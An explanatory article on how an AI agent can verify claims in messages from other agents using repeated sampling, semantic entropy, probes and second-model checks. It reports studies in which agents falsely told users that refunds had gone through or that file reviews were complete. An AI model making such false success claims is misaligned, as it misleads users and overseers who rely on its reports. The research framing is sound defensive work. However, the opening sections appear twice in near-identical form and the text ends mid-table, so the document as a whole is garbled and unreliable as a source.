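# Self-consistency checks for verifying messages from other AI agents

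## What a receiving agent can check in a message

Agents built on large language models often work in groups. One agent takes in a request, others carry out parts of it, and they report to each other mostly in ordinary prose. The agent that makes a claim in a message is the sender, and the agent that must decide whether to act on it is the receiver. One way for the receiver to decide is to run a self-consistency check, which means sampling a language model several times on the same question and treating agreement among the answers, or between the answers and the message, as a sign that the claim is true.

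Suppose a bookkeeping agent sends a payments agent this message: "The invoice total is $4,380, and the client approved it by phone." If the payments agent has the invoice, it can add up the lines ($2,400, $1,250 and $730). The total is therefore a re-derivable claim, meaning one the receiver could work out from material it has. The approval is a reported event, because only the sender could have observed the phone call and the invoice doesn't show whether it took place.

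Sampling can help check the total because the payments agent adds up the invoice itself instead of relying on the bookkeeping agent's work. If the bookkeeping agent made a mistake, the payments agent has no particular reason to make the same one, so ten additions that all come to $4,380 are some evidence for the figure. This evidence is weaker if both agents run on a model that makes the same mistake in every sample. A calculator would do better on a sum, but the sum here stands in for claims that no calculator can settle, such as whether a contract allows a late fee.

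If the receiver asks the payments agent's model ten times whether the client approved, all ten answers come from the same text, which would be the same whether or not the phone call took place. Agreement among them mostly reflects how plausible a phone approval sounds. The receiver learns almost nothing unless its own files contradict the claim, for instance with an email from that morning in which the client disputes the bill. Which claims a receiver can re-derive also depends on what information it has. A receiver that has the message but no invoice cannot re-derive the total either.

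Reported events matter partly because agents do not report their own actions reliably. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some runs, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Such false claims of success occurred in 45% of the failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state of the system.

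More recent models have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the report explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the skipped files. These reports were written for a user, but subagents write similar reports for other agents. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment in its documentation that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

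An agent can send a false report without intending to mislead. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool returned an explicit failure message, the agents reported the failure.

### Messages that arrive intact and still mislead

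*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an agent called the orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each of several subagents. Another agent, the merger, combines their proposals into a final action. If only the orchestrator reads the original request, all the other agents depend on what it wrote down. A model can drop a requirement when summarising, or someone can tamper with it, and the final decision may look the same in both cases.

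Two widely used standards are Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which sets out how agents discover each other and exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a model to tools and data. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that neither gives the receiver a way to check a sender's statements about its own actions without relying on the sender. A2A allows an agent to sign the card that describes it, but Chen and colleagues note that it defines no integrity fields for messages. A secure channel would establish who sent a message, but not whether the sender's claims are true.

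*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic source on what can go wrong with a message in transit. Its taxonomy, built from 31 standards, specifications and earlier studies, separates the origin of a fault, such as a dropped packet, from what the receiving agent sees. The distinction is useful because the two do not correspond one to one. For example, a timeout can come from packet loss, a broken connection or a stalled one. The taxonomy has seven families of fault at the receiver's end, illustrated here with the invoice message.

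| Family | What the receiver meets | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | A message arrives late or misses its deadline | The approval comes after the payment run has closed |
| Availability | A required message never arrives | The payments agent has no total to work with |
| Semantic integrity | A readable message has a changed or misattached meaning | The approval belonged to a different invoice |
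| Parseability and completeness | A message is unreadable or lacks required content | A clause saying the client disputes one line has dropped out |
| Multiplicity | A request or delivery repeats | Two copies arrive and the agent pays twice |
| Ordering and freshness | Messages arrive out of order or out of date | The total predates a credit note |
| Contract validity | Fields or types break the agreed format | The total arrives as words where the system expects a number |

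Zhou and colleagues then injected faults into running systems, using 100 tasks (including web shopping, site administration, software repair and office work), three workflow designs and three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B). Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. For a receiver, the more important figure is the share of failures that were silent, meaning that the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. This share was 20.7% among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records. It was 76.2% for messages that had lost part of their content and 26.3% for messages whose meaning had changed. No failure was silent when the final handoff of evidence was missing entirely. A message that has lost a clause still reads normally, so the loss is harder to notice than a missing message. In one run, an agent whose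 only job was verification accepted a message that had lost three required fields on the way.

The 80.2% reflects the workflows as much as the agents. Under faults, the two designs with a single route for the evidence completed 3.3% and 3.2% of tasks, while the third, which had a second route, completed 53.0%. On a matched set of runs, switching to the design with the second route rescued 19.3 to 27.0% of failures, compared with 0.2 to 4.5% for switching to another model. Fetching the evidence again helped, but resending a corrupted message did not. I expect that repeatedly sampling its own reading of an incomplete message would not help a receiver either, since every sample starts from the same incomplete text.

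## What a receiving agent can check in a message

Agents built on large language models often work in groups. One agent takes in a request, others carry out parts of it, and they report to each other mostly in ordinary prose. The sender is the agent that makes a claim in a message, and the receiver is the agent that must decide whether to act on it. One way to decide is a self-consistency check, which involves sampling a language model several times on the same question and treating agreement among the answers, or between the answers and the message, as a sign that the claim is true.

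Suppose a bookkeeping agent sends a payments agent this message: "The invoice total is $4,380, and the client approved it by phone." If the payments agent has the invoice, it can add up the lines itself ($2,400, $1,250 and $730). This makes the total a re-derivable claim, one the receiver can work out from material it has. The approval is a reported event. Only the sender could have observed the phone call, and the invoice contains no evidence of whether it took place.

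Sampling can help with the total because the payments agent adds up the invoice itself instead of relying on the bookkeeping agent's work. If the bookkeeping agent made a mistake, the payments agent has no particular reason to make the same one, so ten additions that all come to $4,380 are some evidence for the figure. They are weaker evidence if both agents run on a model that makes the same mistake in every sample. A calculator would do better on a sum, but the sum here represents claims that no calculator can settle, such as whether a contract allows a late fee.

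If the payments agent asks its model ten times whether the client approved by phone, all ten answers come from the same text, which would be the same whether or not the call took place. Agreement among them mostly reflects how plausible a phone approval sounds. The agent learns almost nothing unless its own files contradict the claim, for instance with an email from that morning in which the client disputes the bill. Which claims a receiver can check also depends on the documents it has, so a receiver with the message but no invoice cannot re-derive the total either.

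Checking reported events matters because agents do not always describe their own actions reliably. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some runs, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Such false claims of success made up 45% of the failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state of the system.

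Newer models have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. These reports were written for a user, but a subagent's report to another agent is much the same kind of text. Smyth and colleagues also quote a statement in Anthropic's own documentation that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

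An agent can send a false report without intending to mislead. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the input stated plainly that the tool had failed, the agents reported the failure.

### Messages that arrive intact and still mislead

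*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator agent reads the user's request and writes a brief for each of several subagents. A merger agent then combines their proposals into a final action. If only the orchestrator reads the original request, the other agents depend on what it wrote. A requirement can disappear because a model left it out of a summary, or change because someone tampered with it, and the final decision may look the same in both cases.

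Two widely used standards are Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which sets out how agents discover each other and exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a model to tools and data. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that neither gives the receiver a way to independently check what the sender says it did. A2A lets an agent sign the card that describes it, but Chen and colleagues note that it defines no integrity fields for messages. A secure channel wouldn't solve this problem, because it establishes who sent a message but not whether the sender's claim is true.

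*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong in transit. Its taxonomy, based on 31 standards, specifications and earlier studies, separates the origin of a fault, such as a dropped packet, from what the receiving agent sees. The same symptom can have different origins; a timeout, for example, can come from packet loss, a reset connection or a stalled one. The taxonomy has seven families of fault at the receiver's end, and the right-hand column below adds an example of each from the invoice case.

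| Family | What the receiver meets | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | A message arrives late or misses its deadline | The approval comes after the payment run has closed |
| Availability | A required message never arrives | The payments agent has no total to work with |
| Semantic integrity | A readable message has a changed or misattached meaning | The approval belonged to a different invoice |
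| Parseability and completeness | A message is unreadable or lacks required content | A clause saying the client disputes one line has dropped out |
| Multiplicity | A request or delivery repeats | Two copies arrive and the agent pays twice |
| Ordering and freshness | Messages arrive out of order or out of date | The total predates a credit note |
| Contract validity | Fields or types break the agreed format | The total arrives as words where the system expects a number |

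Zhou and colleagues then injected faults into running systems, using 100 tasks (including web shopping, site administration, software repair and office work), three workflow designs and three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Silent failures, in which the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later, matter more to a receiver than the overall failure rate. They made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records. The silent share was 76.2% when messages had lost part of their content and 26.3% when their meaning had changed. No failure was silent when the final handoff of evidence was missing entirely. A missing clause is harder to notice than a missing message, which leaves an obvious gap in the workflow, because the rest of the message still reads well.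 In one run, an agent whose only job was verification accepted a message that had lost three required fields in transit.

The 80.2% reflects the workflows as much as the agents. Under faults, the two designs with a single route for the evidence completed 3.3% and 3.2% of tasks, while the third, which had a second route, completed 53.0%. On a matched set of runs, switching to the design with the second route fixed 19.3 to 27.0% of failures, compared with 0.2 to 4.5% for switching to another model. Fetching the evidence again could correct an error, whereas forwarding another copy of the corrupted evidence preserved it. A receiver that keeps rereading an incomplete message presumably has the same problem, since every sample starts from the same incomplete text.

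All these faults arose in transit. The taxonomy excludes errors that come purely from a model's own reasoning, so it doesn't cover a bookkeeping agent that added wrongly or never called the client. The 20.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a receiver believes a sender that made the mistake itself.

### Three things a check can sample

The idea of trusting agreement goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many lines of reasoning for the same question, and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to agree on the result more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems,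 rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs either a fixed set of possible answers or a way to measure whether two free-text answers agree.

Wang and colleagues observe that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and they suggest low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. This does not authenticate a claim, because the vote only compares a model's answers with each other and involves no sender.

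A receiving agent can test a message by answering the same question several times and measuring the fraction of its answers that match the message. This differs from a model's consistency, which *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) defines as the fraction of its samples that match its own most common answer. Suppose a payments agent checks another agent's invoice total by adding up the invoice ten times, and gets $4,380 eight times and $4,830 twice. Its consistency is 0.8 whatever total the sender gave. The fraction that matches the message is 0.8 if the sender gave $4,380 and 0.2 if it gave $4,830.

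Voting has also become less useful for choosing answers to problems that models now mostly get right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a standard maths set from 98% to 99.6%, at about fifteen times the cost. On 250 questions that require combining documents, the smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 percentage points, equivalent to one question. The study was small and used easy benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much voting helps on hard problems.

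A receiver that checks a message by sampling has to decide what to sample, and the meaning of a score such as nine out of ten depends on that choice.

- **The receiver's own answer.** The payments agent works out the total several times without looking at the message, then compares. This tests the claim against the receiver's material and competence, and it is only available for re-derivable claims.
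- **The sender's answer when asked again.** The receiver puts the question back to the bookkeeping agent and sees whether the figure changes. This can expose a random slip. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues that drew fifteen answers per question from one model and compared them with its initial response; mistakes that came back every time escaped. A sender with a false approval in its notes would presumably repeat that too.
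- **The receiver's verdict on the message.** The receiver reads the message and judges it, perhaps several times over. A prompt in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), for example, tells the receiver to test each claim in the message against the facts stated in the problem, and not to compare it with its own previous answer while doing so.

Results conflict on whether repeating the verdict helps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that a majority vote over verdicts on mathematical proofs was nearly useless, because any one reading is unlikely to spot an error and the majority therefore accepts the flawed proof. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that accuracy rose consistently with repeated evaluations. This difference may be partly due to its method, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to different scores instead of counting accept and reject votes.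 The two papers also tested different tasks.

### Measuring how good a check is

Any check that returns accept or reject has a true-acceptance rate, the share of correct claims it accepts, and a false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims it accepts. A receiver most wants to know how likely an accepted message is to be right. Calculating that requires both rates and the share of all incoming messages that are right.

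Suppose 80% of messages are right, and a check accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it accepts 720 of the 800 right ones and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. About 92% of the 780 accepted messages are right, a modest improvement on the original 80%. The check also rejects 220 messages, 80 of which are right.

The check multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two rates. Here the ratio is 90 to 30, so odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1. If the sender were right only half the time, the same check would raise the receiver's confidence to 75%. In the phone approval example, if a check accepts true and false approvals equally often, the ratio is 1 and the receiver's confidence stays at 80%, however many samples agreed.

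Many checks produce a score, such as the fraction of samples that match the message, and someone has to pick a threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers the acceptance rates for both right and wrong claims. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the score across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three right claims score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right claim scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A receiver that accepts scores of 0.5 or more still accepts one of the two wrong claims, so a check with a respectable AUROC can have a false-acceptance rate that is too high for payments.

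Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had done what they claimed. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models may well do better. However, the judges could read the record of the conversation, which most receiving agents can't.

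### Alternatives to sampling

A receiver can pass the message to a separate checker, like the "Verifier Agent" in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which is instructed to examine each step of another agent's solution and approve or reject it. The receiver can choose a different model as the checker, though *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) observes that agents in multi-agent debates typically share a base model. The receiver can also ask for outside evidence, such as a test it can run or a signed record of the phone call. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, rates such evidence as a stronger check than conversation among models with the same failings.

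## Repeated sampling and the errors it misses

Self-consistency voting uses repeated samples to choose an answer. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 instead use them to judge whether an answer a model has already given is true. Both are meant to detect fluent but false output, usually called hallucination.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) based *SelfCheckGPT* on the idea that facts a model learned in training will stay the same from one sample to the next, while details it invents will vary and often contradict each other. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are private.

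To test it, the researchers had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 27% of them accurate. For each passage, the researchers drew 20 more samples at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output more random than the temperature of 0 used for the originals. They tried five ways of measuring whether the samples supported a sentence in the original passage. The best was to ask a language model whether each sample supported the sentence and average the answers, so a sentence that 18 of the 20 samples support gets an inconsistency score of 0.1.

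The results are measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 73 for finding false sentences and 27 for finding accurate ones, matching their percentages of the data. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 and 67.1, while methods based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored at most 87.5 and 54.0. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score for accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1.

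How well the method works also depends on the kind of question. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) applied it to GPT-4o's answers to 998 competition maths problems. Its scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the correctness labels, compared with 0.78 on the biographies.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Comparing free-text answers is awkward because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" differ as strings but mean the same thing. A simple measure of variation would treat a model that alternates between them as unsure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a solution in *Nature*. It has three steps:

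1. **Sample.** Put the same question to the model several times. The main experiments used ten samples at a temperature of 1.
2. **Group the answers by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

If pᵢ is the probability of group i, the formula is:

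Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The full version calculates pᵢ from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well, sets pᵢ to the group's share of the samples.

Suppose a payments agent asks its model ten times what late fee a contract allows. If nine answers mean 2% and one means 5%, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If four answers mean 2%, three mean 5% and three mean that the contract allows no fee, the entropy is about 1.09. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would trust its reading of the contract in the first case but not in the second. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

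The entropy, like a model's consistency, doesn't depend on what the message claims, so a receiver that uses it also has to check whether the message falls in the largest group of samples. SelfCheckGPT doesn't need this step because it scores a specific sentence against the samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school maths, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping step sometimes fails. In one example, a model correctly gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998, but some samples gave only the year. The method put the two forms in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

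Farquhar and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They set out to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random seed could produce a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded errors learned from false training data (such as common misconceptions), lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They therefore state that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

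They did argue that confabulations are a principal category of error. They based this on semantic entropy outperforming a classifier trained on the model's internal state, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference is fairly weak, because the classifier may just have been poor.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that semantic entropy is unlikely to catch. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, they counted it as a self-consistent error when all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

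For each model, they built two test sets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. The two sets had equal numbers of wrong answers, paired with equal numbers of correct ones. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia), and the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

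| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

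On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy did no better than guessing, and often worse. The probe was the best of the four methods, but its scores also fell, by 0.06 to 0.14.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. In an invented example, a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors and a larger one makes 80 and 50, so the self-consistent share rises from 14% to 38%. The larger model is right more often, but agreement among its samples is a weaker sign of whether a given answer is wrong.

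### How much of the failure is built in

The result for semantic entropy is partly circular. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors because repeated samples agreed, then tested a detector that measures disagreement among repeated samples, so entropy on those errors is bound to be close to zero. Correct answers vary a little on at least some questions, so the errors look more certain than the correct answers and the AUROC can fall below 0.5. Selection also inflates semantic entropy's score on the inconsistent errors, which were chosen because the samples disagreed. Neither figure estimates how well the method would do on an ordinary mixture of errors.

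Samples also resemble each other more at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.0, the setting in both founding papers, so some errors that looked self-consistent might have varied at the higher temperature.

The other detectors' drop in performance is better evidence that these errors are hard to catch. Answer probability is closely related to consistency, so some of its decline was also to be expected. But P(True) and the probe don't compare samples, and both did worse on self-consistent errors in every combination. The trend with size doesn't depend on any detector.

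Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested the circularity directly in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked at questions where all three were wrong. They called an error repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched, a much looser standard than 16 out of 16. An ordinary disagreement score had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower on repeated errors than on scattered ones. But that score was almost perfectly correlated with the measure that defined the two groups, so they did not count the difference as independent evidence.

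They then kept the groups fixed and changed the detector. The gap was still 0.13 to 0.29 when the detector measured differences in wording across the full responses, and 0.08 to 0.26 when it measured differences in meaning. These measures use the same three samples, so they are not fully independent either. For one model, they drew 18 samples per question and used half to define the groups and the other half to score them. The gap was clear on two datasets and nearly disappeared on the third, although each had only 50 questions.

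Their strictest test used two diffusion language models, which write an answer by gradually refining the whole text. The detector used only how the text changed during the refinement of a single sample. For one model, it scored about 0.1 lower on repeated errors than on other errors on all three datasets. For the other, the difference was in the same direction but statistically significant on only one dataset. The detector still scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so they remain partly detectable. A real difference seems to remain after removing the circular part, but it is much smaller than the raw difference.

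Repeated errors were also common. They made up 59 to 77% of the errors in three of the models and 16 to 30% in the fourth, a diffusion model called Dream. These shares depend on what counts as the same answer, and under a stricter test of matching meaning they fell for every model, to as low as 20% in one of the first three. The differences between models are probably more informative. Of 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, only 67 produced a repeated error in both. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Whether an error repeats therefore depends on the model as well as the question, which is the main reason to consult a second model.

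### Agreement in stronger models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. One of the two benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options. In 77% of the GPQA results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

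GPT-4.1's overall error rate on the same questions was 52%, so keeping only the answers with high agreement removed almost none of the risk. A check that required 80% agreement would accept about 83% of the model's correct answers and 71% of its wrong ones. The check would work better on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when that model reasoned step by step before answering, accepting about 73% of its correct answers and 39% of its wrong ones. These rates apply to a model's own majority answer, so they are closest to the case in which the sender and receiver run on the same model.

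The 48% may not generalise, for several reasons. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding reran part of the comparison with a recorded version and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the mini model without being more accurate, but the rerun covered only 48 questions. GPT-4.1 also answered without a prompt to reason first. Some of the agreement reflected a preference for certain answer positions. Althoubi reports that shuffling the options cut the accuracy of Ding's majority answers from 50% to 29%. A message in ordinary prose has no option letters, so this source of false agreement would not affect it.

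Ding also ran an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and reports the same overconfidence at the top of the range. I would treat this as a sign that the problem isn't limited to one developer's models, but not as an estimate of its size. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones answer many more of these questions correctly.

Newer models also usually reason at length before they answer, which could make repeated errors either more or less common. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models (8B and 32B) that have a reasoning mode users can turn on or off, so each comparison used the same weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. The increase was almost as large on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, which suggests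 it didn't arise mainly because the reasoning mode made fewer errors and made them on different problems.

The format of the answer affected how often wrong answers matched more than reasoning did. With reasoning on, two wrong answers matched 19 to 26% of the time on AIME, a maths competition where answers are whole numbers up to 999, and 74 to 77% of the time on the two multiple-choice sets. Sampling therefore protects a receiver better when it re-derives a figure than when it re-derives a yes or no, because there are many more ways to get a figure wrong.

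With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct also fell from 37% to 14% on average, which roughly offset the drawback. This left fewer mistakes to catch, but a receiver running the same model would be more likely to repeat the ones that remained. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not solve this. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests.

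### Calling in a second model

A better formula for measuring agreement among samples is unlikely to improve error detection much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict errors from the pattern of agreement among a model's samples, to estimate how well any method could do with this information. The best existing methods already did almost as well as the network. The network did better when it also had samples from a second model, even a weaker one.

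Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That is encouraging, but Llama could still accept more than 9.6% of Qwen's errors. If Llama gave the same wrong answer as Qwen in 12 of 15 samples, most agreement checks would accept it, but the case would not count towards the 9.6%. The figure also comes from a single pair of models, and Llama is five times the size of Qwen. Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

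Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to build what they call a cross-model probe. An ordinary probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. It needs a set of labelled examples to learn from. The cross-model version works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.
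2. Feed the question and the answer to a second model, and train another probe on that model's internal state.
3. Take a weighted average of the two scores, with the weight that works best on a separate set of examples.

Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer once and doesn't generate anything.

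A receiving agent usually can't see the sender's internal state, so it can't take the first step. It can take the second if it runs a model with open weights and has labelled examples. In a test on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.81, and one on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87. Combining the 70B probe with the Qwen probe raised the score only to 0.88. In this test at least, most of the benefit came from the probe on the larger model, which a receiver could run without access to the sender.

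Xue and colleagues took a different approach that needs only text. Their method calls the second model only when the first model's samples leave the matter in doubt:

1. Draw ten answers from the first model and compute the average disagreement between pairs of them.
2. If disagreement is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, reject it.
3. Otherwise, draw ten answers from the second model and accept only if the two models' answers agree closely enough.

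In the late-fee example, the split of nine to one gives an average disagreement of 0.18, and the split of four, three and three gives 0.66. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, the payments agent would accept in the first case without further checks and call the second model in the second case. If all ten answers differed, the average disagreement would be 0.90 and the agent would reject.

The researchers tested 20 pairs of older open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, on three question-answering datasets. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency alone was about 0.1 on two datasets and 0.07 on the third. Getting 95% of that gain required calling the second model on 72 to 86.5% of questions. The method therefore skipped 13.5 to 28% of calls, which seems modest given that its purpose is to avoid unnecessary ones. A receiver that accepts 70%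 of the gain could skip more than half of the calls.

The bigger problem for a receiver is that self-consistent errors skip the second model. Their average disagreement is close to zero, so they pass at the first stage. The rule therefore saves money by not checking the errors that a second model is most useful for catching. This may also explain why so many calls were needed to get most of the gain.

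A receiver worried about these errors could remove the lower threshold. It would still reject answers when the samples disagree widely, but would send all the others to the second model, even when the samples agree perfectly. This would require more calls to the second model, particularly when checking models whose samples nearly always agree. For GPT-4.1 on the GPQA questions, the second model would check at least 77% of answers.

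## Whether a receiver can tell when to change its answer

A second model gives the receiver another answer to compare with its own, but the receiver still has to choose between them when they differ. Suppose the payments agent has read a contract and concluded that it allows a late fee of 2%. The bookkeeping agent then sends a message saying the fee is 5%. Switching to 5% corrects a mistake if the fee is 5% and introduces one if the fee is 2%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often each happens, because a receiver that makes ten corrections and ten new mistakes scores the same as one that never changes its answer.

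*Beyond Final Accuracy* counts corrections and new mistakes separately, using a procedure called Independent-Communicate-Revise:

1. Three agents running on the same model answer a question without seeing each other's work.
2. The researchers freeze the answers and the reasoning, so that every comparison starts from the same point.
3. Each agent receives a message from one of the others and answers again, with its own earlier reasoning still in view. Three agents make six sender-receiver pairs per question.
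4. The researchers sort the pairs by which agents were right at the start. As a control, they also let each receiver revise its answer without a message.

The correction rate is the share of initially wrong receivers that end up right when paired with a sender that was right. The preservation rate is the share of initially right receivers that stay right when paired with a sender that was wrong.

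Neither the correction rate nor the preservation rate means much alone. A receiver that always copies the sender has a correction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%, and one that never changes its answer has the reverse. Both average 50%, and so does a receiver that copies at random. For example, copying 30% of messages regardless of content gives a correction rate of 30% and a preservation rate of 70%. The average exceeds 50% only if the receiver follows right messages more often than wrong ones.

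### Answers with and without reasoning

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four question sets: MedQA (medical exams), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the MedQA results. Each rate is based on 116 pairs.

| What the receiver had | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
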